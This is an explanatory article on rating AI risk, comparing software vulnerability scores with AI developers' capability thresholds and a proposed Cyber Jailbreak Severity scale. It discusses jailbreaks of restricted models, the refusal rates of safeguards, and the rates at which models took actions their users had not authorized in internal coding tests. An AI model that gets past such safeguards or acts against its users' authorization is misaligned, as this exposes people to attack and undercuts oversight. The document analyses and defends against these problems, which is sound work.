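The deadlines are maximums, so agencies can still use EPSS to decide which flaws to fix first. Securin, which sells a competing risk score, complains that SSVC sets deadlines but not the order in which to fix flaws. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs advises defenders to combine KEV, EPSS and knowledge of their own systems. His advice seems sensible for flaws outside KEV, where the table has the least evidence about attackers.

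A shared order of work may matter most when agencies are short-staffed. Cybersecurity Dive reports that many agencies have small security teams and incomplete records of their machines. Software makers also sometimes need more than three days to produce a patch, so an agency may have to disconnect an important system. CISA says agencies should be able to meet the three-day deadline.

CISA could replace CVSS without adopting EPSS partly because it already had KEV, a record of confirmed attacks. *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in October 2026 CISA gave agencies only a few days to fix flaws that could let hackers take over government web servers without a password. It was still unclear how many attacks had succeeded, but CISA did not need to estimate that number to set a deadline. An AI developer could write a similar table,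 with questions such as whether anyone can download the model and whether criminals have already misused it. But deadlines for a kind of harm that has never happened could not be based on confirmed cases, so they would depend much more on the developer's unstated estimates of likelihood.

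## Capability tiers in AI companies' safety frameworks and in law

AI developers already work with rules that resemble CISA's table. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a safety framework that lists dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and calls for extra safeguards or scrutiny once a model crosses it. The frameworks don't require anyone to state a probability, but someone has to decide where to set each threshold, whether a model has crossed it and whether the safeguards are good enough, and those decisions are hard to make without some view of likelihood.

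### Thresholds at three companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). It sets two thresholds in each area: High, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for models that could open new ones. In biology, a model is High if it can give "meaningful assistance" to novices trying to "create known severe threats". It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without a human.

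OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

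In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also from OpenAI, reports that this kind of monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating more than three weeks after the announcement. It had in effect decided that an unconfirmed chance of Critical capability justified the pause and the extra computing, without saying how large that chance was.

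Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the cybersecurity level if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Staff run early warning evaluations and set an alert threshold that a model is expected to cross before it reaches the critical level. An alert leads to closer analysis, with outside experts if needed.

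Before Google DeepMind releases a model that has reached a critical level, staff have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the "appropriate governance function" has to agree. The company also recommends minimum protection for the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. In April 2026 it added lower, "tracked" levels, including one for biological and similar attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

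Anthropic's policy has changed the most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original version, which required safeguards for each capability level and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not implement them in time. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which centers on regular Risk Reports and a published roadmap of safety goals. The policy still has capability thresholds, and in May Anthropic revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects part of Anthropic's board, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and has had to approve the reviewers.

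Anthropic (2026) has acknowledged that its thresholds are hard to apply. In February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required one only for models that had crossed the threshold.

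### What the industry agrees on

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the cyber thresholds of its member companies. Most of these thresholds concern a model's ability either to help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or to carry out a whole attack by itself. Nearly every company also treats discovering previously unknown flaws as an important step.

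The companies' cyber thresholds differ enough that a model could easily cross one and not another. Amazon's covers help given to a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, and counts only what the model adds to other public research and tools. Meta defines its threshold by an outcome, such as an automated break-in to a fully patched corporate network. As the Forum recorded it shortly before the February rewrite, Anthropic's threshold was the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks".

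The Frontier Model Forum admits that words like "significant" and "material" leave developers to decide how much uplift is too much. It also notes that most frameworks focus on unskilled attackers, although skilled and well-funded ones may be able to do the most harm.

Another open question is whether a little help for many novices should count the same as a lot of help for one group. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 novices a 1-in-100,000 chance of carrying out a major attack that none could have managed before. That adds 0.1 expected attacks. Raising one competent group's chance from 10% to 20% also adds 0.1. An uplift study would find almost no effect in the first case and a large one in the second. To see that the two are equally dangerous, the developer would need to know how many people would try.

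### Astra from test scores to tier

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much judgement is needed to turn a test score into a tier. For the High threshold in biology, OpenAI ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge and compared each score with an "indicative threshold" based on expert performance.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
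|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI set the thresholds by judgement. For three of the tests it used the 80th percentile of expert scores, which only about one expert in five beat. It had tested 12 experts on the unpublished protocols, so that threshold is close to the third-best score. For the tacit-knowledge test it instead based the threshold on the experts' most common answer to each question.

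Refusing dangerous questions lowers a model's score without making it any less capable, so OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer to get an upper bound. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right, which is below the threshold, but counting the 16 it refused or only partly answered raises the total to 54, which is above it. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra separately, leaves refused questions out of its own scores. By that method Astra would have got 38 out of 44, or 86%, and would still have passed.

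Astra therefore exceeded three of the four thresholds. OpenAI thinks two of those three tests may be saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish between strong models, and is considering retiring them. It gives no rule for how many tests a model has to pass. It decided to treat Astra as High "precautionarily", and said that further laboratory studies might change that decision. This caution seems reasonable, since the laboratory trial described earlier, which found no significant benefit for novices, used much weaker models.

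OpenAI used four tests of biological design, three of them new, for the Critical threshold, and Astra fell short on all four. It came closest when predicting how well variants of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, below the threshold of 0.600. Both Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529, would have passed a threshold of 0.500. OpenAI calls the threshold preliminary and says it is based on expert guidance. For the three new tests, it surveyed 14 outside experts and acknowledged that setting a threshold was difficult.

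The card gives no pass marks for cybersecurity, so OpenAI had to compare the evidence directly with the definition. A model can qualify as Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a browser and an operating-system kernel, and were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke the kernel's security within 12 hours.

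The security firm Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI had to judge whether all this amounted to "many" hardened systems. A stricter reader could have decided that two were not many and kept Astra at High. "Hardened" is no clearer, and the Frontier Model Forum reports little agreement even on what counts as best practice in security. OpenAI took the cautious reading, which took time and money.

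### From the tier to the release

OpenAI could release Astra, which was rated Critical, only if the company found that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". This judgement concerns likelihood as well as capability.

The evidence comes mainly from tests of the safeguards. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. SecureBio found that a version with biological safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2%. Four private companies looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write attacks, and says it has added protections against them.

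None of these figures is the probability that someone will do serious harm. If each jailbreak attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time:

1 − 0.915²⁰ = 0.83

The real figure could be much lower, because OpenAI ran this test without the additional filters that protect the released product. It could also be higher, because attackers learn from their failures. A successful jailbreak is only one step towards an attack. To convert a refusal rate into a probability of harm, OpenAI would have to estimate how many people will try, how persistent they will be, and how often an attack will succeed only because of the model's help.

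OpenAI considered several scenarios for such an attack, including a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each one it assessed whether Astra would reduce the skill, time or money an attacker needs, but the card includes no estimate of how likely any of them is. The Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on a longer internal report, and OpenAI's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

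### Likelihood without a number

Google DeepMind defines its thresholds partly by likelihood. Expected harm depends partly on probability, so test scores alone cannot show whether a model adds "expected harm at severe scale". Before release, Google DeepMind considers its safeguards adequate if they have reduced "the increase in likelihood of harm" to an acceptable level, which the framework does not specify. Its staff can take into account how often people have tried to misuse similar models, how widely the company plans to release this one, and how well the safeguards hold up in tests.

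The company can also consider what other public models can do. If a competitor's model is just as capable and less well protected, releasing its own may add little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but it could lower standards across the industry, because each company could cite the others' models to justify weaker safeguards on its own.

Anthropic goes further than the other two companies by saying that its Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but its summary of the policy gives no figures.

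The closest thing to a likelihood in OpenAI's card is a rate of misaligned actions by the models themselves, rather than misuse by people. Before releasing GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, OpenAI simulated its use on 50,319 internal coding tasks and had the results checked for actions that went against what the user wanted or had authorized. GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags with a severity of 3 or more, a rate of 0.083%, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model received a flag with a severity of 4.

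These numbers come with a defined event, a population of cases and a label for each case, which is most of what a checkable probability needs. But a clean record proves little about rare events. Even with zero severity-4 flags in 50,319 tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 17,000 at 95% confidence, or about 60 flags per million tasks, assuming the tasks were independent. OpenAI also warns that its employees' coding tasks differ from what the public does with the model.

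### Capability limits and risk limits

The Frontier Model Forum describes four kinds of threshold. Compute thresholds, based on the computing power used in training, are the easiest to measure, but more compute does not always mean more danger. Risk thresholds address the danger directly but depend on estimates that are hard to make reliably. Outcome thresholds are based on how much the model would help bring about a particular disaster, and assessing this requires realistic scenarios. Capability thresholds track risk better than compute thresholds do and are easier to measure than risk itself, and most companies have chosen them for cybersecurity.

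Capability tiers are practical mainly because a developer can test a capability before release, without guessing how many criminals there are or what they want. An outside laboratory can also repeat the test. Koessler and colleagues favoured capability limits for similar reasons, but wanted companies to use risk limits to help set them.

Setting a capability limit in this way brings the guesses back in. Suppose a company will accept a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that its model makes a catastrophic attack possible. It expects 200 groups to try to use the model for one, and believes that its safeguards will stop 95% of them, leaving 10. The model can then raise each remaining group's chance of success by no more than

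0.001 / 10 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

| Groups that try | Share stopped by safeguards | Groups remaining | Largest acceptable uplift per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 200 | 99% | 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 2,000 | 95% | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |

These figures are invented, but the capability limit varies by a factor of 50 across the rows even though the company tolerates the same risk in each. A company that writes "significant uplift" into its framework has implicitly chosen one of these rows. If there are more attackers or someone finds a reliable jailbreak, the right limit changes even for the same model.

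In their 2025 paper *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argued that accepted risk thresholds already exist for nuclear and other safety-critical systems, and that AI companies have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones of their own. They also argued that the public should decide democratically how much risk to human life is acceptable, and that AI used in defence and critical infrastructure should meet the standards that already apply there.

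Their argument about who should decide is strong, and it does not depend on anyone's ability to forecast. A government could set the 1-in-1,000 limit in the example and leave the company to show that it meets the limit. That is difficult to show because an attacker chooses when to act and adapts to the safeguards, whereas aircraft engineers can test a component thousands of times and calculate how often the whole system will fail. Researchers have built models that estimate the probability and cost of AI-aided cyber attacks, but a company using them to show that it meets the limit would depend heavily on the accuracy of those estimates.

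A company could reasonably use both kinds of limit. Capability tests are good at showing when a model needs serious safeguards, as they did with Astra in August, but they cannot show whether those safeguards are good enough. On that question, outsiders would learn more from even a rough probability range, with its assumptions written down, than from the word "sufficient".

### Duties in European and American law

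Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of showing that they comply with the AI Act, agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm for each systemic risk they identify. They also normally define risk tiers by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not yet reached. Signatories also estimate when they expect to have a model that passes the highest tier they have reached, and they can give this as a range of dates or a probability distribution.

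The Code weakens the duty to estimate probability by accepting estimates in words, as CSET pointed out. A developer could report that an attack was "unlikely" and its impact "high", and no later event would prove the estimate wrong. The forecast of when a model will reach the next tier is easier to check because it gives a date, but it concerns capability rather than harm.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. The law covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is far higher, at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The law counts a risk only if it is "foreseeable and material", which again refers to likelihood without giving a number.

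To deal with these differences, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. The document notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the computing-power thresholds that both laws use to decide which models they cover. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's threshold is ten times higher.

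### A proposed national hazard scale

A US proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would have government agencies, rather than companies, define the tiers. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set a common scale of AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control over AI. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies and have full access to their models to check that the safeguards matched the hazard level.

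The proposal has two precedents. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into hazard categories, mainly by how much radioactive material they hold and how far the harm from a release could spread. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention describes four biosafety levels for laboratories, and the level depends on factors such as how easily a germ spreads, how serious the disease is and whether a treatment exists. In both systems, the grade mostly reflects how bad an accident could be, and higher grades come with stricter precautions.

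With a common scale, a model could no longer be above Amazon's threshold but below Anthropic's, and the company selling a model would no longer decide what counts as dangerous. But nobody has a unit for uplift comparable to the weight inspectors use for plutonium, so government scientists would face the same questions about refusals, saturated tests and the word "many" that OpenAI faced with Astra.

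The scale would also need a way to decide how much protection is enough at each level. For this, nuclear regulators supplement hazard categories with probabilities, such as the British limit on the risk of death per plant-year. If the agencies recorded AI incidents by hazard level, they could at least find out whether models at higher levels were involved in more harm, and whether the required safeguards had reduced it.

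## The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

A new jailbreak can overturn a company's judgement that a model's safeguards are good enough for its tier, sometimes within a day. In June 2026, a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of Anthropic's Mythos model, led the US government to impose export controls, although there was no agreed way to rate the jailbreak's severity. Anthropic then drafted a five-level scale for this purpose, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS).

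### The Fable 5 dispute

According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, US officials heard within days of Fable 5's release that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it, apparently obtaining information useful for cyberattacks. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, wherever they lived. The government had never used export controls to restrict an AI model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

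Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and "non-universal", meaning that it worked on only a few requests, and objected that the evidence was verbal. The administration stressed that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it. Neither the jailbreak's scope nor the credibility of whoever reported it shows how much an attacker would have gained. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that in Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the same demonstrations. If those tests were sound, an attacker would have gained very little from the jailbreak.

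By 1 July the government had lifted the controls, and Anthropic had trained a better classifier, an AI filter that runs alongside the model and blocks dangerous requests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation verified that it stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the episode had exposed the industry's lack of a consistent approach to jailbreaks, and that it was working on a scoring rubric with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies (Quartz, 2026). *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) described the published draft of the rubric on 3 July.

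Developers can't eliminate jailbreaks, so they need to sort them by severity. In June, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Many jailbreaks are also harmless. Anthropic blocks some innocent requests as a safety margin, which it made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A user who gets past the filter may therefore obtain only help that Anthropic would have liked to give.

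### Four axes and five levels

Under Anthropic's draft, a rater scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What the rater judges | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many tasks, targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or kinds of attack |
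| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The rater adds the scores, and the total determines the level: None (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). The top score for capability gain is 4, and a jailbreak that scores 0 on it is CJS-0 regardless of its scores on the other axes.

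Two of the axes involve different kinds of skill. Capability gain depends on how much hacking knowledge the model supplies, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker has to be at prompting language models. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who gets ten proposed attacks, only two of them real, still needs an expert's judgement to identify those two.

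The first axis also gives more weight to helping experts than to helping novices. That makes sense if experts do most of the damage, but it would underrate a jailbreak that gave a little help to very many novices.

The total sets a minimum level, which raters can raise if they think the rubric underestimates the risk. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has led to something dangerous in itself, such as the discovery of a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software; the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other unfixed problems.

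This rule raises the average level. Suppose 100 jailbreaks all deserve CJS-2, and the rubric puts 60 of them there, 20 at CJS-1 and 20 at CJS-3. Even reviewers who spotted every mistake could correct only the 20 at CJS-1, so the average would rise from 2.0 to 2.2 and all the remaining errors would be overratings. In an emergency, overrating is probably the better kind of error. The rule also stops a developer from lowering a bad rating afterwards, but the developer can still choose low axis scores to begin with, as one CVSS user admitted doing to reach the label that seemed right.

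### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging program Log4j. If somebody had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to discover the flaw when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today has zero capability gain and is rated CJS-0.

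By this reasoning, the June jailbreak might also have been CJS-0, or close to it, if weaker models could do as much. The scale's first axis therefore supports the argument its author was making in a dispute with the government. The argument may still be right, since an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere loses little when one company fixes its model. But given the developer's interest in the result, someone else should make the comparison with other models.

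A moving baseline also makes the levels a poor guide to the overall danger. Suppose only one model can find a certain class of flaw, and attackers who jailbreak it hack 100 companies in a year. The next year, five models can find such flaws, and attackers hack 500 companies. A jailbreak of any one of the five would now score zero for capability gain, since attackers could use the other four. The zero is about right as a guide to whether fixing that jailbreak would help, but a minister who saw the levels fall might wrongly conclude that the problem was going away.

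### Likelihood in the total

The last two axes are about likelihood, although Anthropic says they describe how quickly a jailbreak "can become a real-world problem". Discoverability affects how many attackers have the technique, and ease of weaponization affects how many of them manage to use it. The first two axes mix likelihood with severity. More capability makes an attack more likely to succeed, but the top score also requires severe consequences. A broad technique can do more damage because it can reach more targets, and it is also more likely to help with every step of a long attack, which makes the attack more likely to succeed.

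Adding the scores hides these differences. Consider two invented jailbreaks:

| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

R would let experts do serious damage, but it is hard to use and only a trusted researcher knows about it. S is public and easy to use but gives attackers little. Both get the same level, yet they call for different responses. A developer facing R has time to build a proper fix as long as the details stay secret, but R could become much more dangerous if they leaked. A developer facing S should expect people to be using it already, and could start by looking for them. Publishing the four scores beside the level would preserve this information.

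There is one condition under which adding would be correct. Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential, with each one several times more serious than the last. Suppose each point on any axis stood for a threefold increase in one factor of expected harm, such as the number of attackers who have the technique or the damage that each attack does. Three extra points would then always mean

3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times the expected harm,

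no matter which axes they came from. Adding the scores would amount to multiplying the underlying quantities, R and S would be equally dangerous on average, and the scale would escape the objection to arithmetic on ordered categories that critics raised against CVSS.

Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit" but does not say which quantity is supposed to grow. The phrase "several times" is also vague. CJS-4 is three steps above CJS-1, so it would be 27 times as serious if each step were threefold and 1,000 times as serious if each were tenfold. That difference would matter to a government deciding whether a CJS-4 jailbreak justifies shutting down a popular model.

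Discoverability shows how hard it would be to make every point represent the same increase in danger. If ten people know a technique and somebody publishes it where a million people see it, the number who know it rises about 100,000-fold. If each point represented a threefold increase, that rise would take more than ten points on a single axis, and even capability gain only goes up to 4. A leak would therefore change the real danger far more than it changed the score.

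The wording of that axis will also cause disagreements. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute took less than six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning one that worked across many different requests. If such a team keeps its discovery secret, one rater could score the jailbreak 0 because a trusted reporter is withholding it, while another could score it high because a second team might find it the same day. CVSS analysts disagree in much the same way about whether a malicious PDF counts as a network attack.

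Raters could reduce the problem by measuring effort. In tests that Anthropic reported in January, attackers worked for more than 1,700 hours on one set of defences without finding a universal jailbreak, which is a very different result from six hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead estimates how much money an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, based on tests under identical conditions. A rubric could assign discoverability points by cost, for instance one point for every tenfold fall in price, so that two laboratories could check each other's scores.

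### Other versions of the scale

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for AI developers, took up the idea in November. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on the 10th that the Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These correspond closely to the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. Ferreira's headline does not mention discoverability, but that does not show that the Forum dropped it. Dropping it could be justified, because a technique can become public in an afternoon and a severity rating is easier to use if it stays valid for longer.

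CNAS had suggested a different set of four axes in June, before Anthropic published its draft:

- Universality: does the jailbreak work for one prompt, for many in one field, or across several fields?
- Depth: does it work for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent?
- Unlocks: how dangerous is the material it releases, and could people already get it elsewhere?
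- Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it?

Three of these overlap heavily with Anthropic's axes. Depth is the useful addition, because a jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer is much less dangerous than one that keeps working while the model runs an attack for two days. CNAS does not add the axes together. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and match the government's response to the result. In June, the agencies could have used this procedure to check Anthropic's claim that weaker models were equally capable.

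OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guides to software security, is developing a broader scale, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It covers data poisoning, manipulation of models and misaligned agents as well as jailbreaks, and OWASP is starting with the risks of AI agents. Like CVSS, it produces a numerical score and has an online calculator, and its designers have added decision trees from SSVC, the method behind CISA's patching table. According to Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the project, AIVSS had reached version 0.8 by the summer, and the other founding members include people from NIST, the National Security Agency, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic.

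### The CVSS comparison and the question of ownership

Resilient Cyber's main worry is that the AI industry will repeat what happened with CVSS, a severity score meant as a common language that organizations used to decide what to fix. The article overstates how badly CVSS did by likening it to picking flaws at random, but the worry is reasonable. A CJS level is a single word, so it is easy to put in a contract or regulation, and rules such as "fix every CJS-3 within a week" could appear well before anyone knew whether CJS-3 jailbreaks were the ones that mattered.

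The article also notes that the four axes don't account for where the model is running. A jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that can change a company's live systems. Resilient Cyber expects most organizations to leave this context out, as many did with the optional metrics in CVSS.

Anthropic's reply, in effect, is that people need shared terms before they can make good forecasts. It presents the draft as a way for developers and governments to discuss jailbreaks "in consistent terms", and the June dispute supports the point. If both sides had scored the same four axes, they would at least have learned that they disagreed about capability gain, and somebody could have tested other models to settle it. This argument supports the four scores better than the total, because when two people agree on "CJS-3", one may be picturing R and the other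 S.

Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades will lack credibility, and would prefer OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance or the Coalition for Secure AI to maintain it. Moving the work from Anthropic to the Frontier Model Forum means that one company no longer controls the wording, but the companies being graded still own the scale. The Forum's practical advantage is that its members already have a confidential channel for comparing ratings. According to its *FMF Information Sharing*, they agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, which can include jailbreaks.

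Outside researchers have less access, and a jailbreak that never reaches the right team is not given a severity level. In AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, people who look for jailbreaks complain that developers often provide no clear way to reach that team, and say they have had to contact staff they knew personally. They also observe that Anthropic has an open reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks but a closed programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk.

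In the same year that Anthropic proposed CJS, a severity scale for jailbreaks, its security teams recommended EPSS, a likelihood score, for prioritizing software patches. The two choices are compatible because EPSS could draw on years of recorded attacks, while CJS had no such record. The recommendation of EPSS suggests that Anthropic would also value a likelihood score for jailbreaks if somebody could build one.

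### Testing the levels against misuse

FIRST can defend CVSS by saying it never meant the score to measure risk, but Anthropic can't defend CJS that way. Anthropic names "the real-world risk" a jailbreak creates as a major consideration in grading, and CJS scores how easily attackers can find and use the technique. Jailbreaks rated at higher levels should therefore lead to more misuse, but nobody has reported testing whether they do.

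To test the scale, raters would grade each jailbreak when the report arrived and lock the grade before anyone knew whether attackers would use it. Investigators who had not seen the grades would then record whether anyone had used the jailbreak in an attempted attack within a fixed period, such as 90 days. If the scale works, the share of jailbreaks used in attempted attacks should rise with each level.

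A small sample would provide little evidence about whether higher ratings mean greater danger. Suppose attackers misuse 4 of 20 jailbreaks rated CJS-4 and 1 of 20 rated CJS-3. If the two levels were equally dangerous, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about one time in six. If the counts were 40 of 200 and 10 of 200, the gap would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

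The response to a high rating could also spoil the comparison. Suppose a CJS-4 jailbreak has a 1% chance of misuse on each day that it works, and a CJS-2 jailbreak has a 0.1% chance. The developer rushes to block the first within two days and takes 60 days over the second. If the days are independent, the chances of misuse are:

CJS-4: 1 − 0.99² = 2.0%

CJS-2: 1 − 0.999⁶⁰ = 5.8%

A simple count would make the lower level look almost three times as dangerous, even though its daily risk is a tenth as high. Investigators would therefore have to count misuse per day of exposure, which requires knowing when each fix took effect. Publishing the levels could distort the results in the other direction by drawing attackers to Critical jailbreaks.

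Misuse rates alone would not test the exponential claim, which concerns the severity of consequences as well as their frequency. Investigators would also have to record the damage from each incident and compare the average damage per jailbreak at each level, counting jailbreaks that nobody misused as zero. One very large attack could dominate those averages for years.

If developers kept the four axis scores as well as the totals, they could use the same records to check which outcomes each axis predicts. Discoverability and ease of weaponization might predict how often attackers use a jailbreak, while capability gain might predict how much damage they do when they succeed. If so, the scale's owners could stop adding the two kinds of score together and report a severity level alongside an observed rate of misuse.

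## Models that put probabilities on AI-aided cyber attacks

It could take years to record enough misuse to estimate the rate of attacks at each level of a jailbreak scale. SaferAI, a research organization that works on AI risk management, has tried to estimate the likelihood and cost of misuse without such a record. Its researchers ask security specialists how an AI model with a given test score would change each part of a cyber attack, then combine the answers into an expected annual loss in dollars. This is the most developed attempt so far to turn capability tests into probabilities of harm.

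*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that numbers make a risk assessment easier to correct. If researchers predict a tenfold increase in damage and losses stay flat, they know to revise their assumptions. The aim is to let researchers say, for example, that if a model scores above a certain level on a test, the expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion with 90% confidence. A regulator could compare that figure with a limit on risk.

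### From a test score to an annual loss

The method has six steps. First, the researchers choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. They leave out unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking power stations.

Second, they split each scenario into factors:

Expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

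An attempt succeeds only if every necessary stage succeeds, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each stage, given success in the earlier ones. The researchers take the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 goals that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network or gaining administrator rights.

Third, they estimate a baseline, meaning the value of each factor when attackers get no real help from AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives one baseline in full. It covers gangs of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in web applications. The gangs copy the company's data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. The researchers based their estimates on crime statistics and security companies' reports, and an outside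 specialist reviewed the estimates.

| Stage of the attack | Low estimate | Most likely | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Mapping the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
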